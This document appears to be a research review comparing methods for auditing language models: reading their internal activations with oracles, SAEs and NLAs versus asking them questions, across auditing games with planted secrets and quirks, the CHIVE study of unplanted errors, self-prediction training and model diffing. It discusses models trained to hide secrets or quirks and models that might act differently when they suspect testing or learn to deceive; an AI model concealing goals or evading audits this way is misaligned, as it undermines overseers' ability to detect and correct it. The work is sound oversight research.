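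This is the largest advantage for reading in any of these comparisons, but it probably comes from how the models were trained. When every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time, even when the text is about something else. Minder and colleagues found that removing the average difference made the models worse at predicting their training documents. Adding unrelated text to the training weakened the traces considerably, and when half the training text was unrelated, GPT-5 no longer did well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left few or no detectable traces. An auditor of a commercial model therefore shouldn't expect anything like 91 per cent. The method also needs a copy of the model from before the suspicious training.

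Cywiński and colleagues ran into the same problem. In an earlier draft, they trained the Taboo and gender models without unrelated conversations, and white-box methods worked unrealistically well on the Taboo models. For the final version, they added ten unrelated examples for each one that taught the secret. AuditBench's results fit this pattern, since white-box tools gave a clear average gain only on models trained on documents about the behaviour.

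Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 models directly to have a quirk and made another 96 by distillation, in which a clean model learns from the answers of a model that already has the quirk. Both kinds showed the quirk about equally often, but activation oracles identified it 41.1 per cent of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3 per cent in the distilled ones. The rate was 5.6 per cent for models distilled from those that had learned their quirk through preference training (DPO).

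They suggest that directly trained models are easier to read partly because their training texts are so unnatural. A distilled model learns from another model's ordinary-sounding answers, so it doesn't pick up this signature. But no simple method reliably made a quirk hard to read. In eight comparisons, mixing in unrelated data clearly lowered the oracles' accuracy twice, raised it twice and left it about the same four times, which conflicts with the more consistent effect Minder and colleagues found.

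All the models in that study had only about a billion weights, but the results mean that the builder of an auditing game can make reading a model's internals look strong or weak without changing what the model does. The same is true of asking the model, as AuditBench's raw-text tool shows.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues looked for odd behaviours that ordinary models already have, rather than planting them, and ran experiments to find out what causes them. In their method, CHIVE, a language model reads 30 responses to the same prompt, picks out something unexpected, and edits the prompt in several ways to see which edits change the behaviour.

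In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down, and adds min. When max is 10 and min is 2, the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 makes the range 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses.

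The names probably misled Gemma, because "max" suggests the largest possible result. When the investigator renamed the two numbers "a" and "b" and left the calculation unchanged, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses. With "upper" and "lower", which also suggest limits, Gemma made the mistake about 57 per cent of the time. Removing the rest of the program raised the error rate only slightly, from 87 to 93 per cent.

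Karvonen and colleagues turned each experiment into a claim for another model to judge, such as "renaming the parameters would change how often this mistake occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The example is true because renaming changed the rate by 83 points. The same claim about removing the surrounding program would be false.

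A predictor read the original conversation and the claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE on the target model up to five times. The score is AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

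| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Conversation and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Conversation and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The researchers got the same result with Qwen3-8B as the target, including when they let Qwen reason in writing first. With Opus as the predictor, more tool calls and more tokens per call made no difference. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

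The tools did change the predictor's answers, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. In one case, Gemma recommended the model MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The edit added a reminder that a chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions never mentioned the difference between models that can and can't generate text, so the predictor correctly predicted that the reminder wouldn't help.

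In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", a famous streamer's name that it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were full of references to famous streamers, which led the predictor to attribute Gemma's choice to the streamer's fame. Without the NLA, the predictor found that "xqc" appeared in the prompt only as that default, and it answered correctly.

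Karvonen and colleagues think the tools fail because they describe the parts of an explanation without connecting them. An NLA might mention both the parameter names and the range of results, but not that one caused a mistake about the other. Of 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions stated the causal link in only three. Vaguer hints were common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation.

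This could explain why the same kinds of tools do better in auditing games. A secret word may stand out in a model's activations because it appears nowhere in the conversation. But the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt already, so the hard part is identifying which of many features mattered.

### What the result rules out

The predictors could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues had to forbid changes because editing the prompt would reveal the answer, and editing the activations would nearly reveal it. This excluded some of the most useful things an investigator can do with a model's internals. The comparison also omitted gradient methods, which did best in *Pando*, although they measure something close to what CHIVE tests. The result therefore counts against three activation-reading tools but doesn't count against white-box access in general.

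Anyone with access to the model can rename two parameters and see what changes, so nobody needs to predict the effect. Reading tools would be most valuable where no such experiment is possible, such as when an investigator wants to know whether a model acted differently because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues see their test as a proxy for those cases. A tool that can't explain a coding mistake is harder to trust about a hidden motive, but the two tasks are different enough that it could fail at one and still be useful for the other.

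Supporters of reading tools often say the tools are mainly useful for suggesting explanations that investigators can then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues also questioned this. They took four cases from the NLA paper, including one in which Claude answered English messages in Russian, and described only the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. Both models had finished training before the paper appeared. Each model listed five possible causes per attempt, and for every case, the cause the NLA had pointed to was among the first three in at least 6 of 10 attempts.

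So a capable outsider could have thought of these explanations without reading anything. The NLA could still help an investigator who has three plausible guesses, because a description that supports one of them gives her a place to start. But in CHIVE, the tools didn't help with choosing between plausible explanations. They may be more useful for deciding which of thousands of transcripts to look at, but CHIVE didn't test that.

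### Training models to predict themselves

The second half of the study tests whether models can learn to explain themselves. Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's experiments to train Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. After a model responded to a prompt, they asked it whether a particular edit would have changed its behaviour, and trained it to answer yes or no correctly.

Both models improved substantially on new cases, including some from a different source of prompts. They also improved on tasks they hadn't trained for. In one, a user described a quarrel, said who they thought was at fault, and asked the model to judge. The researchers then asked the model whether it would have given the same verdict without the user's opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B said in every case that its answer would have changed, so it was right half the time. After training, it was right about 86 per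 cent of the time.

For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same conversations and questions. On the new CHIVE cases, both trained models scored within 0.03 AUROC of Opus. After training, asking a model about itself worked about as well as asking a stronger outside model to read the conversation.

The trained models might still have been using information that only they had. To test this, the researchers repeated Binder and colleagues' comparison, training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 examples of Qwen's behaviour, then training both on examples of Llama's. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model did, so there was no sign of privileged access. The models seem to have learned what an outsider could learn from the same evidence.

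*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same pair of models, on the narrower task of saying whether a planted hint had affected an answer. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ. The effect may be fragile, or models may need to learn the general patterns in their behaviour before private information can help, and learning those patterns would take longer on such a varied set of tasks.

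They also trained the models to give full explanations and tested whether the explanations helped other models predict the effects of edits. They helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. Strong predictors did better with the conversation alone.

Reading the models' internals added nothing here, as the case for a shrinking advantage would predict, but not because the models had special knowledge of themselves. A capable outsider reading the conversation already did so well that neither a tool for reading internals nor the model's own account could easily do better.

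### Better investigators

If the main alternative to reading a model's internals is black-box investigation by a capable outsider, that alternative should improve as language models do. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two methods for finding unexpected differences between two models, such as an old version and a new one. One method uses an SAE. In the other, simpler method, a language model compares the two models' responses to the same prompts, groups the differences it notices, and summarises each group.

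The two methods were about equally accurate. In a comparison of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both found that the newer one used more tables. The simple method's output described the newer version as one that "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method identified the pipe and hyphen characters that draw them. A count confirmed that the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent.

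The SAE in this study analysed the responses using the activations of a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, rather than those of the models being compared. The result therefore shows that a language model can match a more elaborate way of analysing text, but not that asking a model can match reading its internals. Neither method detected that one of Cywiński and colleagues' models assumed its users were women, because the assumption hardly ever showed in its answers to those prompts. Kempf and colleagues think access to the internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption.

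They expect methods like theirs to improve as language models become more capable, but they didn't measure this. Black-box investigation also has room to improve. In AuditBench, scaffolding raised its success from about 35 to 58 per cent with the same investigator. Scaffolding partly made up for Haiku's poor use of its tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues think this may matter less as agents improve. But a stronger investigator might also have understood the hint about programming competitions that Haiku failed to use, and so could get more from reading internals too.

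Minder and colleagues repeated their audits with a weaker investigator, and the advantage of reading over asking grew. This suggests that a better investigator depends less on reading, at least when the traces are so obvious that even a weak one can interpret them. The two strong investigators, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed no clear difference in performance. Skill might help more when the traces are subtler.

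### Comparing targets of different sizes

None of the studies here isolates how the target's capability affects the gap between reading and asking. AuditBench comes close to having the right models for this. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours in Qwen3-14B as in the 70-billion-weight Llama, using the same training methods. But they report only how strongly the Qwen models show the behaviours and how often those models confess, not how well an investigator does with each tool. Even with those results, a difference between Qwen and Llama could come from the model family instead of size.

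Minder and colleagues tested the widest range of sizes, from 1 to 32 billion weights, including two Qwen3 models at 1.7 and 32 billion that had learned the same kinds of false facts. The investigators' grades showed little clear difference between target models, apart from slightly lower grades on Gemma 2 9B. But this analysis combined investigators who could read the models' internals with those who could only ask questions, so the gap between the two groups could have changed with model size even if their combined grades did not. Narrow training also left obvious traces in these models, which would make it hard to tell from them whether larger models are harder to read in more realistic cases.

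The other comparisons are even weaker. CHIVE found no benefit from reading the internals of models with 8 and 27 billion weights, but the models came from different families and had different behaviours to explain. Cywiński and colleagues used a 70-billion-weight model for the encoded instruction and 9-billion-weight models for the other secrets, so size and task changed together.

A proper test could apply AuditBench's recipes to several sizes of one model family and give the investigator scaffolded questions with and without a reading tool. It still would not show whether a large model that learned to deceive on its own would be as easy to read as one that researchers trained to keep a secret.
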